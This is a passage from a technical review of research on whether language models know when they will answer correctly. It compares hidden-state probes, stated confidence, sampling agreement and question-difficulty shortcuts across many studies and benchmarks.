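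For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier on the same marks but gave it only an embedding of the question, a list of numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes from the text. It had no access to the hidden states of the model whose success it predicted. The table gives each method's range of AUROCs across the six models after training only on TriviaQA.

| Test questions | Probe on the model's hidden states | Classifier on the question text |
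|---|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| Which country won an Olympic event | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
| GSM8K | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

On trivia, where the probe had the best chance, the text classifier did better than the probe for five of the six models. A more flexible text classifier, built from decision trees, beat the probe for all six, with AUROCs from 0.834 to 0.898. Both classifiers were trained on which questions each model got right and wrong, and neither used the model's internal states.

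The probe did better on most of the other sets. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues argue that the text classifiers had learned accidental features of trivia questions, while the probe had found a signal of the model's own competence that the question text does not contain. The first claim is plausible, but the comparison does not establish the second, because the hidden states of any capable language model may encode how famous a person or a city is. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores, and most other models would know those dates too. The probe's advantage may be only that hidden states encode fame better than text embeddings do.

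As with P(IK), the ranking transferred better than the threshold. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the trivia direction ranked the city questions with an AUROC of 0.842. But with a threshold set on trivia, only 51.5% of its yes-or-no predictions were right, compared with 76.2% for a direction and threshold fitted to city questions. A developer using such a probe on new material would need some marked answers from that material to set the threshold.

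The trivia direction failed on GSM8K in all six models. The researchers suggest that models represent success at recalling facts differently from success at mathematical reasoning. Directions fitted to the narrower fact sets were also mostly at right angles to each other, which suggests that some of them captured features of one dataset rather than correctness in general.

Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt demanded an answer. These questions scored lower than the ones the same models answered incorrectly, although the researchers had labeled both kinds of reply as incorrect when fitting the direction. They conclude that the direction also captures confidence. This seems reasonable as a description of the correlation, but they didn't test whether changing the hidden states would change the replies.

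### Mathematics, code and longer reasoning

Hidden states can contain information about success in mathematics, despite the failure on GSM8K. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on marked answers to maths and coding problems. They fitted the weights by logistic regression instead of taking a difference of averages, and read the state from the last few tokens of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.84 on three maths sets, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on the words in each problem, which gave rarer words more weight.

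On coding problems, the hidden states added less. For one small Qwen coding model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the word-based classifier. For a distilled DeepSeek model, the word-based classifier did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.83 against the probe's 0.81. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on code.

They also compared two notions of difficulty, using competition problems with ratings based on human students' results. One probe predicted the human rating and another predicted the model's own success rate. The first probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the human ratings, while the second's had a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64 with the success rates (1 would mean a perfect match in order). The success rates were less precise than the human ratings, though. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open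 OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, each rate came from only five attempts, so noise could have lowered even a perfect probe's score.

Longer reasoning made success harder to predict. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned briefly, it got 86.6% of the maths problems right and the probe had an AUROC of 0.78. At the highest reasoning effort, accuracy rose to 92.0% and AUROC fell to 0.64. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, still reached 0.76, so much of the information seems to remain in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Any probe used at that point is also limited, because the model's success may depend on reasoning steps it has not yet taken.

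These probes can already save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used one probe for each of five model settings to send every problem to the setting with the best balance of predicted success and cost. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this matched the 92% accuracy of the best single setting at about 70% lower cost. A developer who wants to cut costs this way doesn't need to know whether the probes detect the model's self-knowledge or the problem's difficulty.

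### What an accurate probe leaves undecided

A probe trained to predict one property may instead learn another that usually goes with it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an example in a model that passes text through the same layers repeatedly. The researchers trained a probe to predict which multiple-choice option the model would choose. On 155 wrong answers, the probe picked the model's actual choice only 17.4% of the time and the correct option 69.7% of the time. The probe had mostly learned to identify the correct option, but this showed only in the errors because the model's choice was usually correct. Similarly, a probe trained to predict whether a model will answer correctly may have learned how obscure the question is.

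That case also suggests that a model can have information in its hidden states and not use it in its answer. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) tested for this directly with two probes, one trained to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. The first probe was right more often than the model on every benchmark tested, and the second often predicted the model's choice with more than 90% accuracy. The model may have had the right answer and not used it, but the first probe was trained on correct answers from each benchmark, so some of its advantage may come from that training.

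Experimenters can test for use by steering, that is, adding a direction to the hidden state and watching what changes. But the direction that best detects a property may not be the best one for changing it, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found in three open models. They compared directions of this form:

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

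Here Δμ is the difference between two averages, as in the probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, and Σ<sub>W</sub> describes how the hidden states vary within each group. A small λ gives less weight to directions in which the states vary widely for other reasons, which improves detection. As λ grows, the formula approaches the plain difference of averages. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to this plain difference than the best direction for detection was, in every model.

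Sadeghi and Becker also built a direction for "unknown" by comparing trivia questions that a model got right at least once in six attempts with those it never got right. Steering towards "unknown" made the models abstain more often. Among questions the model never got right, abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points where its wrong answers had varied, but only by 2 to 5 points where it had repeated the same one. The direction can affect whether a model answers, mainly when its answers were already inconsistent, but this doesn't establish that the model relies on the direction without steering.

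## Confidence stated in words

Anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is, even though most users can't read its hidden states or token probabilities. Researchers call the reply verbalized confidence. They ask for it in several ways, and the method they use affects the number they get.

The simplest method is to ask the model for an answer and a number together. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked OpenAI models for a best guess and a confidence as a percentage. Other researchers ask for the confidence in a second request, after the model has answered. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asked for an integer from 0 to 100 and allowed no reasoning. The second request can also offer phrases to choose from. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*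 (2026) includes the model's earlier answer and lists ten classes, from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1).

A model can also give several guesses, each with a probability. For the capital of Australia, it might reply with Canberra at 70%, Sydney at 25% and Melbourne at 5%, and the researcher would record Canberra as the answer and 70% as the confidence. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, took this idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident if they consider alternatives before responding. For problems with several steps, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tried asking for a confidence in each step and multiplying the results:

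$$C=\prod_{i=1}^{n}C_i$$

Ten steps at 95% each come to about 60%.

### The first comparisons

After pretraining, companies train chatbots to produce responses that people prefer. Tian and colleagues found that this training generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's token probabilities. They then tested whether five chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, could state better-calibrated numbers. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (science exam questions) and all 817 from TruthfulQA. Many commercial models didn't offer token probabilities, so they sampled ten answers and used the share that matched the most common answer instead. The table gives the ECE for GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT.

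| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| One guess, probability requested in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| A phrase, converted using a survey of 123 people | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
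| A phrase, converted using marked answers | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

Stating a number with the answer gave a lower ECE than sampling on all three datasets, and asking for four guesses reduced it further. Much of this advantage disappeared when GPT-3.5 gave a single answer in one turn and its probability in the next. The low ECEs in the last row are due in large part to how the researchers converted phrases to numbers. They replaced each phrase with the accuracy of other answers that used it, which would lower the ECE even if the model used the same phrase every time.

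On TriviaQA and SciQ, the stated numbers were not much better than sampling at ranking answers. Tian and colleagues measured this by keeping only the most confident answers, plotting accuracy against the share kept, and taking the area under the curve. On TriviaQA, the area was 0.869 for sampling, 0.879 for stated numbers with one guess, and 0.896 with four guesses. For GPT-4, stating one number cut the ECE on TriviaQA from 0.078 to 0.024, but the area fell slightly, from 0.950 to 0.937. The exception was TruthfulQA, where stating one number raised the area from 0.418 to 0.545 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.462 to 0.622 for GPT-4.

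Xiong and colleagues obtained worse results on questions that involved reasoning, law or ethics. Averaged over eight datasets, ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, and GPT-4 had the best AUROC, at only 0.63. After reasoning step by step, GPT-4 got 93.6% of the GSM8K maths problems right and gave 100% confidence for every answer, including the wrong ones. Its ECE was therefore only 0.064, but its confidence gave no indication of which answers were wrong.

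In the same study, agreement among five sampled answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. It raised GPT-3.5's average AUROC from 0.564 to 0.730, and from 0.548 to 0.927 on GSM8K. The improvement on professional law was smaller, from 0.522 to 0.656, probably because a mistaken belief about the law produces the same wrong answer repeatedly, whereas a slip in arithmetic leads to a different wrong number each time. Repeated errors may also explain why sampling had no such advantage over stated confidence on Tian and colleagues' factual questions.

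Wei and colleagues compared stated confidence and answer frequency as guides to accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with a single answer each. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, they were right more often at higher percentages, but consistently much less often than they claimed. The researchers then asked each question 100 times at temperature 1 and recorded how often the most common answer appeared. For o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, this frequency roughly equalled the accuracy. For example, if the most common answer appeared in 60 of the 100 attempts, it was right about 60% of the time.

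The questions made the models look worse than ordinary ones would, because the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. That can't fully explain why o1-preview overstated its confidence, since how often it repeated an answer roughly matched how often that answer was correct on the same questions. Repeated sampling gave a better estimate of its accuracy than the percentage it stated.

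### Signs of human phrasing

Xiong and colleagues found that the models they tested mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, in multiples of 5. Similar patterns occur in the kind of text used to train such models, and the researchers suggested that the models were imitating people. A model may copy how people write about confidence or how sure they are about a particular question. Its habits may also come from post-training, the later training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

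Of the patterns in models' stated confidence, rounding looks most like something copied from human writing. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews evidence that people treat multiples of 5 as round numbers and use them when they don't need precision or don't know the exact value. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested whether models still favour these numbers on unusual scales. On the standard scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5.2 chose a multiple of 5 in 94.2% of its replies. On a scale of 3 to 38, it did so in 58.3%, although only 7 of the 36 available whole numbers are multiples of 5. The smaller of two Qwen models gave a number clearly outside that scale in 21.2% of its replies. Both results would come from a habit of writing certain numbers rather than from a judgement about the answer.

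Rounding does little harm by itself, since a model that wrote only 50, 70 and 90 could still be well calibrated. Models' heavy use of a few values is a bigger problem. Across the six models in Dai and Wang's main comparison, the three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of replies. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 in 42.1% of cases and was right in 85% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68.4% of cases and was right in 79% of them, barely more than its overall accuracy of 78%.

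Those figures are hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.79 that Dai and Wang report for Gemini. On a single set of questions, they would limit AUROC to about 0.57, because so many right and wrong answers would tie at a confidence of 100. All the figures are averages over three benchmarks, so the AUROC could be somewhat higher than that, but the reported value needs checking before anyone relies on it.

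A high default level of confidence could come from human text or from post-training. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, cite two explanations from earlier work. First, in online forums, confident wording often appears in questions, while hedges often appear in answers. Second, people prefer responses that sound certain, so preference training rewards certainty. The second explains a high default more directly, since a model trained on hedged forum answers should learn to hedge. Testing this would require comparing the same model before and after post-training, and Dai and Wang compared only different models.

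A model's stated confidence also depends on the format of its answer. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations that called for uncertainty. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it gave a number, usually the 5 that stood for "certain". If the model had copied a person's judgement of these cases, its certainty should have been similar in all three formats. The difference suggests that the model has a separate tendency to write high numbers.

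Certainty phrases also follow the conventions of each language. Linguists have found that Japanese speakers hedge more than English speakers, while German and Mandarin speakers use more expressions of strong certainty. Rathi and colleagues gave three models the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages and told them to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases expressed weak certainty. It expressed strong certainty in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German ones and 80% of its Mandarin ones. Its accuracy varied much less, from 76% to 81%, so differences in knowledge can't explain the differences in wording.

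Some of the variation may come from the method, because speakers of each language supplied the example phrases in the prompts and other speakers rated the strength of GPT-4o's wording. The pattern is still good evidence of copied wording, which isn't necessarily a mistake. In a separate experiment, Rathi and colleagues found that bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. A Japanese "I think" may therefore express less doubt than its English translation. However, GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin.

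It is harder to show that a model has copied people's judgement. GPT-3.5's stated confidence was far too high on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, but its sampled answers also agreed with each other far more often than they were right. So the model may have stored the misconceptions as facts rather than copied people's judgement.

### Calibration of models in 2026

By 2026, the best models' stated confidence was fairly close to their accuracy on some tests. Dai and Wang report an ECE of 0.08 for GPT-5.2 across general knowledge, school maths and misconceptions, compared with 0.15 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports lower calibration errors for two models on multiple-choice questions about future scientific results, 0.033 for GPT-5.4 and 0.022 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other models in that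 study had errors of at least 0.2. On questions about whether a future advance was feasible, every model was overconfident, with errors between 0.16 and 0.31.

Results are much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, released in 2025, got 40% of them right and had a calibration error of 56 on a percentage scale. A model with the same accuracy that claimed 96% confidence every time would have had about the same calibration error. Some of the apparent overconfidence came from mistakes in the exam, since a wrong answer key can make a confident, correct answer count as a mistake. After the researchers revised faulty items, accuracy rose to 48% and the calibration error fell to 49. On the revised items alone, accuracy rose from 19% to 49% and the error fell from 74 to 45.

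A model's confidence can also match its accuracy on average and still give little help in finding its errors. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested whether models could tell real portraits from generated ones. Most of the models tested in June were overconfident, by as much as 29 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, had an average confidence within 0.1 points of its accuracy. But among the models tested in July, average confidence was at most 12.4 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

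Models still often express high confidence in wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on questions whose evidence was buried. Of 167 wrong answers, the models gave 120 a confidence above 80 and only 15 a confidence below 50. These numbers alone don't show how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, because the models may have given right answers even higher confidence.

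A model's confidence on open mathematics problems can be far too high and still be useful for choosing what to work on. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model's estimates of its chance of solving each of 87 conjectures averaged 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 50% would give, but it ranked solved problems above unsolved ones more often than not, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved two of the 42 problems to which it gave a 50–59% chance, and three of the eight to which it gave 80–89%. The AUROC is only a rough estimate because there were just nine successes, but a mathematician with time to check a few proofs would do better to start with the problems rated 80–89%.

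### High scores on trivia, none on three short texts

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 TriviaQA questions. Confidence stated with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, while agreement with three further samples scored only 0.765 and 0.790. This reverses Xiong and colleagues' result with older models. The change may reflect better models, but the questions also differ, and three samples allow only four levels of agreement, which produces many ties. Agreement also missed some errors because all three extra samples repeated them, as happened with four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight.

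The AUROCs are imprecise because the models made so few errors. Each of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers accounts for a ninth of the pairs of right and wrong answers, so changing the confidence of one could move the score by up to 0.11. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that the automatic marking had counted as wrong. They reclassified four of DeepSeek's answers and three of Sonnet's as right and dropped one disputed question, leaving 99. They describe no similar check of answers marked right, so some wrong answers could still be counted as right.

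The wording of the request affected the stated confidence even when the answer stayed the same. Meyer and colleagues asked about each answer again, once with a paraphrased prompt and once by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong. The confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. For between 4% and 9% of answers, it crossed 0.8, a threshold that could decide whether a person checks the answer.

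Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, found almost no useful information in stated confidence. Lee showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked which was written by a 17-year-old male, which by a 28-year-old female and which by a 45-year-old male. The models gave a confidence for each match. The table shows accuracy and average confidence when the texts came without context, and the correlation between confidence and correctness across four versions of the task.

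| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0.02 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost matched its accuracy, but its confidence did not indicate which matches were right. Only Claude Fable 5 showed a significant positive correlation between confidence and correctness, and it was weak. Lee concludes that stated confidence predicts which model produced an answer far better than whether the answer is correct. This holds for most pairs of models, but not for Gemini and DeepSeek, whose average confidence across the four versions was nearly the same (88.3% and 88.0%).

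Lee's study has 3,225 scored responses, many more than Meyer and colleagues collected, but all 3,225 concern the same three texts. The matches within a session also depend on each other, because a model that assigns one text to the wrong author must also misassign at least one other. Lee presents the work as a case study and warns against treating its accuracy figures as typical of other writing.

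Both results can hold, because the questions vary in difficulty in one test and hardly at all in the other. A simple model of stated confidence makes this clearer. Write *c* for the confidence that model *m* gives on question *i*:

$$c_{m,i}=a_m+b_m\,e_i+\varepsilon_{m,i}$$

Here *a* is the model's usual level of confidence, *e* is how easy the question looks, *b* is how strongly the model responds to that, and ε is everything else. TriviaQA mixes famous facts with obscure ones, so *e* varies widely. The two models got more than 90% of the questions right, so to score well they mainly had to lower their confidence on the few that looked hard. In Lee's test, *e* can hardly vary because the same three texts appear in every session. Most of the remaining variation in confidence comes from differences in *a* between models, which identifies the model but gives no information about the answer.

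Lee also chose texts that defy expectations. The youngest author wrote the most formal answer, and the oldest wrote casually about ice hockey. Stereotypes about age therefore point to the wrong authors, much as Koriat's deceptive questions brought wrong answers to mind. This may be why some models were more confident when they were wrong. The texts give no ages for a model to look up or recall, so the test is weak evidence about confidence in stored facts.

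In this simple model, information about whether a particular language model knows a particular answer would appear in ε. Meyer and colleagues' high AUROCs could come from *e* alone, and they made no comparison that would separate the effect of *e* from that of ε.

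## How much of the signal is question difficulty

In the example of models A and B, a rule based only on question difficulty had a high AUROC without using any information about either model. Researchers have tried to measure how much difficulty contributes to real models' scores, either by training a classifier that sees only the question or by comparing many models' confidence on the same questions.

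### A self-knowledge test with one answer key

Some tests of self-knowledge measure only what a reader could learn from the question. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built a dataset called SelfAware from 1,032 questions that three annotators agreed were unanswerable, such as "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" They added 2,337 similar questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. A model does well if it expresses uncertainty about the first group and not about the second. The score is F1, which penalizes both kinds of mistake:

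$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here TP is the number of unanswerable questions that got an uncertain reply, FN is the number of unanswerable questions that didn't, and FP is the number of answerable questions that did. GPT-4 scored 75.47% on a sample of 100 questions, and two human volunteers averaged 84.93%.

Each question is labelled answerable or unanswerable, and the labels are the same for every model. Yin and colleagues argue that models train on Wikipedia and so plausibly know the answers to the answerable ones. But GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of these correctly, and text-ada-001, a small early OpenAI model, answered 2.48%. A model with GPT-4's accuracy that knew exactly which questions it would get wrong, and expressed uncertainty about all of them, would flag all 1,032 unanswerable questions. It would also flag about 1,340 answerable ones, so its F1 would be 61%. A model with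 text-ada-001's accuracy and the same perfect self-knowledge would score 48%. GPT-4 scored higher than either, partly because it didn't express uncertainty about some answerable questions that it got wrong.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, object that sorting these questions requires reading comprehension but no self-awareness. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" counts as unanswerable whether the respondent is a tiny model, a huge one or a person. The dataset can still show whether a chatbot invents facts about 2050, but researchers continue to use it as a test of self-knowledge. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes it that way and reports only how often models refuse the unanswerable questions. A model that refused every question would score 100% on that measure.

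### Three shortcuts

Seo and colleagues extend their criticism to classifiers that predict whether a model will answer incorrectly. They consider only predictions made before the answer, because a classifier given the answer could check it. They divide the information in the hidden state into a question side, which covers anything that different models could share, such as the topic and the format, and a model side, which covers what is particular to this model, such as whether it has stored the fact.

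A classifier can exploit at least three properties of a question set, one of which is an incomplete answer key. ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, includes one about Daniel Bernoulli's field of work. The key accepts only "physics", although he was also a mathematician, so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. From enough cases like this, a classifier can learn to predict failure on any question about someone's field of work.

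A classifier can also use a question's topic as a shortcut for predicting whether a model will answer correctly. On ParaRel, Llama-3-8B's success rates for many topics were close to 0% or 100%, so recognizing the topic gave a classifier most of the information it needed. Such a classifier would predict failure on every question in a weak topic, including the ones Llama can answer.

A question's format also affects how likely a model is to answer correctly, since guessing succeeds half the time on a yes/no question and almost never on an open one. On Mintaka, a set of trivia questions written by crowd workers, Llama got 73% of the yes/no questions right but 40% of those that asked for a number.

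### Subtracting the question's share

Nobody can list every shortcut, so Seo and colleagues estimate their total effect. Like Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, they train a classifier to predict a model's success from a text embedding of the question, but they take the embedding from sBERT, a model with only 22.7 million parameters. They assume that sBERT captures the question's topic and format but knows too few facts to resemble Llama in what it has stored. The classifier's score is the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). Write *A* for a measure of accuracy such as AUROC, *s* for Llama's hidden state, *s′* for sBERT's output, and φ and φ′ for the classifiers trained on each:

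$$\mathrm{AQE}=A(\varphi'(s')),\qquad \text{model-side share}\approx A(\varphi(s))-\mathrm{AQE}$$

The question-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.83 on ParaRel and between 0.67 and 0.70 on the other five datasets. Researchers had previously reported AUROCs above 0.80 on similar data as evidence that hidden states reveal what a model knows.

Seo and colleagues then removed the shortcuts they could identify. They dropped Mintaka's yes/no and number questions and HotpotQA's questions that compare two given options. For Mintaka, ParaRel and Explain (a set of requests to explain a named person, place or work), they trained on some topics and tested on others. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3-8B.

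| Dataset | Question only | Hidden states | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ParaRel, original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, fewer formats and new topics | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA, original | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 |
| HotpotQA, no comparisons | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Explain, original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
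| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

Seo and colleagues report differences of 0.085 and 0.122 for the original versions of Mintaka and HotpotQA. They seem to have subtracted the figures for HaluEval, another dataset in the study, so the table uses each dataset's own figure.

The hidden-state classifier lost accuracy on every dataset, most on ParaRel, where its AUROC fell from 0.888 to 0.703. Some of that loss may not come from shortcuts. A classifier trained on some topics will do worse on others if the model represents its knowledge of them differently, and the directions that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found for different kinds of fact suggest that this happens.

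### Whether the two shares add up

The subtraction assumes that the question's share and the model's share add up to the total, but AUROC isn't additive. In the example of models A and B, the difficulty rule scored 0.92 over all 100 questions and perfect self-knowledge scored 1, so the subtraction gives self-knowledge a share of 0.08. On the 40 middling questions alone, the difficulty rule is at chance, so the same self-knowledge gets a share of 0.5. The share grew, though the model was the same, because there were fewer questions where difficulty could predict whether the model would be right.

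In the table, the difference grew on three of the four datasets after the shortcuts were removed. Seo and colleagues conclude that the classifier then made more use of model-side information, but it may have used the same information as before while the question duplicated less of it. The result also depends on the measure. On HotpotQA, the difference in AUROC rose from 0.104 to 0.178, but the difference in the share of correct yes-or-no predictions fell from 3.0 percentage points to 0.3.

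Seo and colleagues present their subtraction as a special case of Shapley analysis, a method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A full Shapley value would average the gain from adding self-knowledge first, when a guess scores 0.5, and adding it last, after the difficulty rule:

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.5)+(1-0.92)\bigr]=0.29$$

The subtraction keeps only the second term, so it attributes to the question all the information that both sources could have supplied. Researchers can't compute the first term for a real model because nobody knows how to isolate the model-side information in a hidden state.

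Other errors could push the estimate either way. If Llama's hidden states encode fame better than sBERT's output does, the subtraction counts that advantage as self-awareness. The question-only classifier is also trained on whether Llama answered correctly, so it could learn that Llama is weak at history, and the method would count this knowledge about Llama as information about the question. Testing on new topics removes most of this second error.

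Seo and colleagues also tested a signal that they expected to contain little about the question: the probabilities Llama assigned to its most likely first tokens when instructed to answer in one word. On ParaRel's new topics, this measure had an AUROC of 0.731, higher than the hidden-state classifier's 0.703. It also scored higher on the reduced versions of Mintaka and HotpotQA, but not on Explain. They argue that a single number can't encode topic or format. But it can still encode difficulty, as the difficulty rule in the example does. The measure's success on new topics therefore shows that it generalizes well, but not whether it is specific to Llama.

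### One scale and twenty thresholds

If confidence mostly reflects how hard a question looks, different models should be confident about the same questions. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested this with 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks that cover general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific code. For SQuAD, they withheld the Wikipedia passage that normally comes with each question and asked each model whether it could answer without it. The models gave a brief reason and then a yes or no.

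Ordinary correlations would understate how much the models agree. Suppose two models rank 100 questions in exactly the same order, but a cautious one says yes to the easiest 20 and a bold one to the easiest 80. Their answers have a correlation of only 0.25, although they differ in nothing except where they draw the line. Tetrachoric correlation corrects for this. It assumes that a continuous signal *z*, with a bell-shaped distribution, lies behind each answer, and that model *m* says yes to question *i* when the signal exceeds the model's own threshold:

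$$z_{m,i}>t_m$$

The share of questions to which a model says yes determines its threshold. For each pair of models, Moran and Whiting then found the correlation ρ between the two signals that would reproduce how often both said yes:

$$P(\text{both yes})=P(z_1>t_1,\;z_2>t_2\mid\rho)$$

In the example of the cautious and the bold model, ρ is 1.

Factor analysis looks for a few underlying scales that could explain the whole table of correlations. If one scale is enough, the table is nearly "rank-one", which means that the correlation between any two models *j* and *k* is roughly the product of two numbers:

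$$\rho_{jk}\approx \ell_j\,\ell_k$$

Each ℓ describes how closely a model follows the common scale. In the earlier equation for stated confidence, the models would then share *e*, how easy a question looks, and differ mainly in *a*, their usual level of confidence. Moran and Whiting also found that a model's share of yes answers on one benchmark partly predicted its share on others. Lee similarly found that stated confidence identifies the model.

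The next table shows how much of the variation in confidence the two largest factors explained. It also shows the correlation, across questions, between the main confidence factor and the main factor in the models' actual results. The last column covers only contested questions, where between 10% and 90% of the models said yes and between 10% and 90% were right.

| Benchmark | First factor | Second factor | Link with results, all questions | Contested questions |
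|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SQuAD | 55% | 29% | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 48% | 17% | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| LegalBench | 36% | 31% | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| MATH | 25% | 12% | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Omni-MATH | 36% | 21% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| SciCode | 37% | 18% | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Moran and Whiting call the confidence tables for factual recall approximately rank-one. That fits MMLU-Pro and arguably SQuAD, but LegalBench has two factors of nearly equal size. Moran and Whiting attribute part of the second factor to models that say yes, or no, to almost everything, because such models' correlations are hard to estimate. *LLM Metacognition*, a post from Pareto AI, where both researchers work, covers an earlier version of the SQuAD test. It reports that randomly shuffled answers alone produced a second factor of about 25%, but one of its captions puts the effect at about 2%, which would be far too small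 to explain a factor of 29%. The method's assumptions failed on the mathematics and coding benchmarks, so Moran and Whiting treat those factors as exploratory only.

Pareto AI also tried to reproduce the common scale inside one model. The team found a direction in Mistral-7B's hidden states that separated its yes answers from its no answers, and steered the model along that direction with varying strength. When they used the best strength for each of 19 other models, Mistral gave the same answer as that model about 80% of the time. Much of this agreement could be chance, because two models that each say yes to a random 80% of questions would agree on 68% of them.

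### The questions that models disagree about

A common scale doesn't by itself rule out self-monitoring. Models train on much of the same text, so a fact that is rare for one is usually rare for the others, and 20 models that each checked their own memory would still mostly agree on which questions they could answer. The models' results on SQuAD were even more alike than their confidence, with the first factor explaining about 68% of the variance. Testing for self-monitoring therefore requires questions on which the models' results differ.

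Testing only on contested questions is a step towards that. Many benchmark questions are so easy that almost every model gets them right, or so hard or garbled that almost none does. Models recognize many of these, which produces much of the correlation between confidence and results. Removing them, like removing the 40 easy and 20 hard questions in the example of models A and B, leaves the contested questions. This reduced the correlation from 0.59 to 0.23 on SQuAD and to zero on MATH.

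Some of the link survived on SQuAD and MMLU-Pro, so Moran and Whiting's word "collapses" is too strong for those two. Removing both ends of a scale also lowers a correlation even when the relationship in the middle is unchanged. A second version of the MATH test asked models that had solved a problem with the help of worked steps whether they could have solved it without the steps. In that version, the correlation fell only from 0.36 to 0.34.

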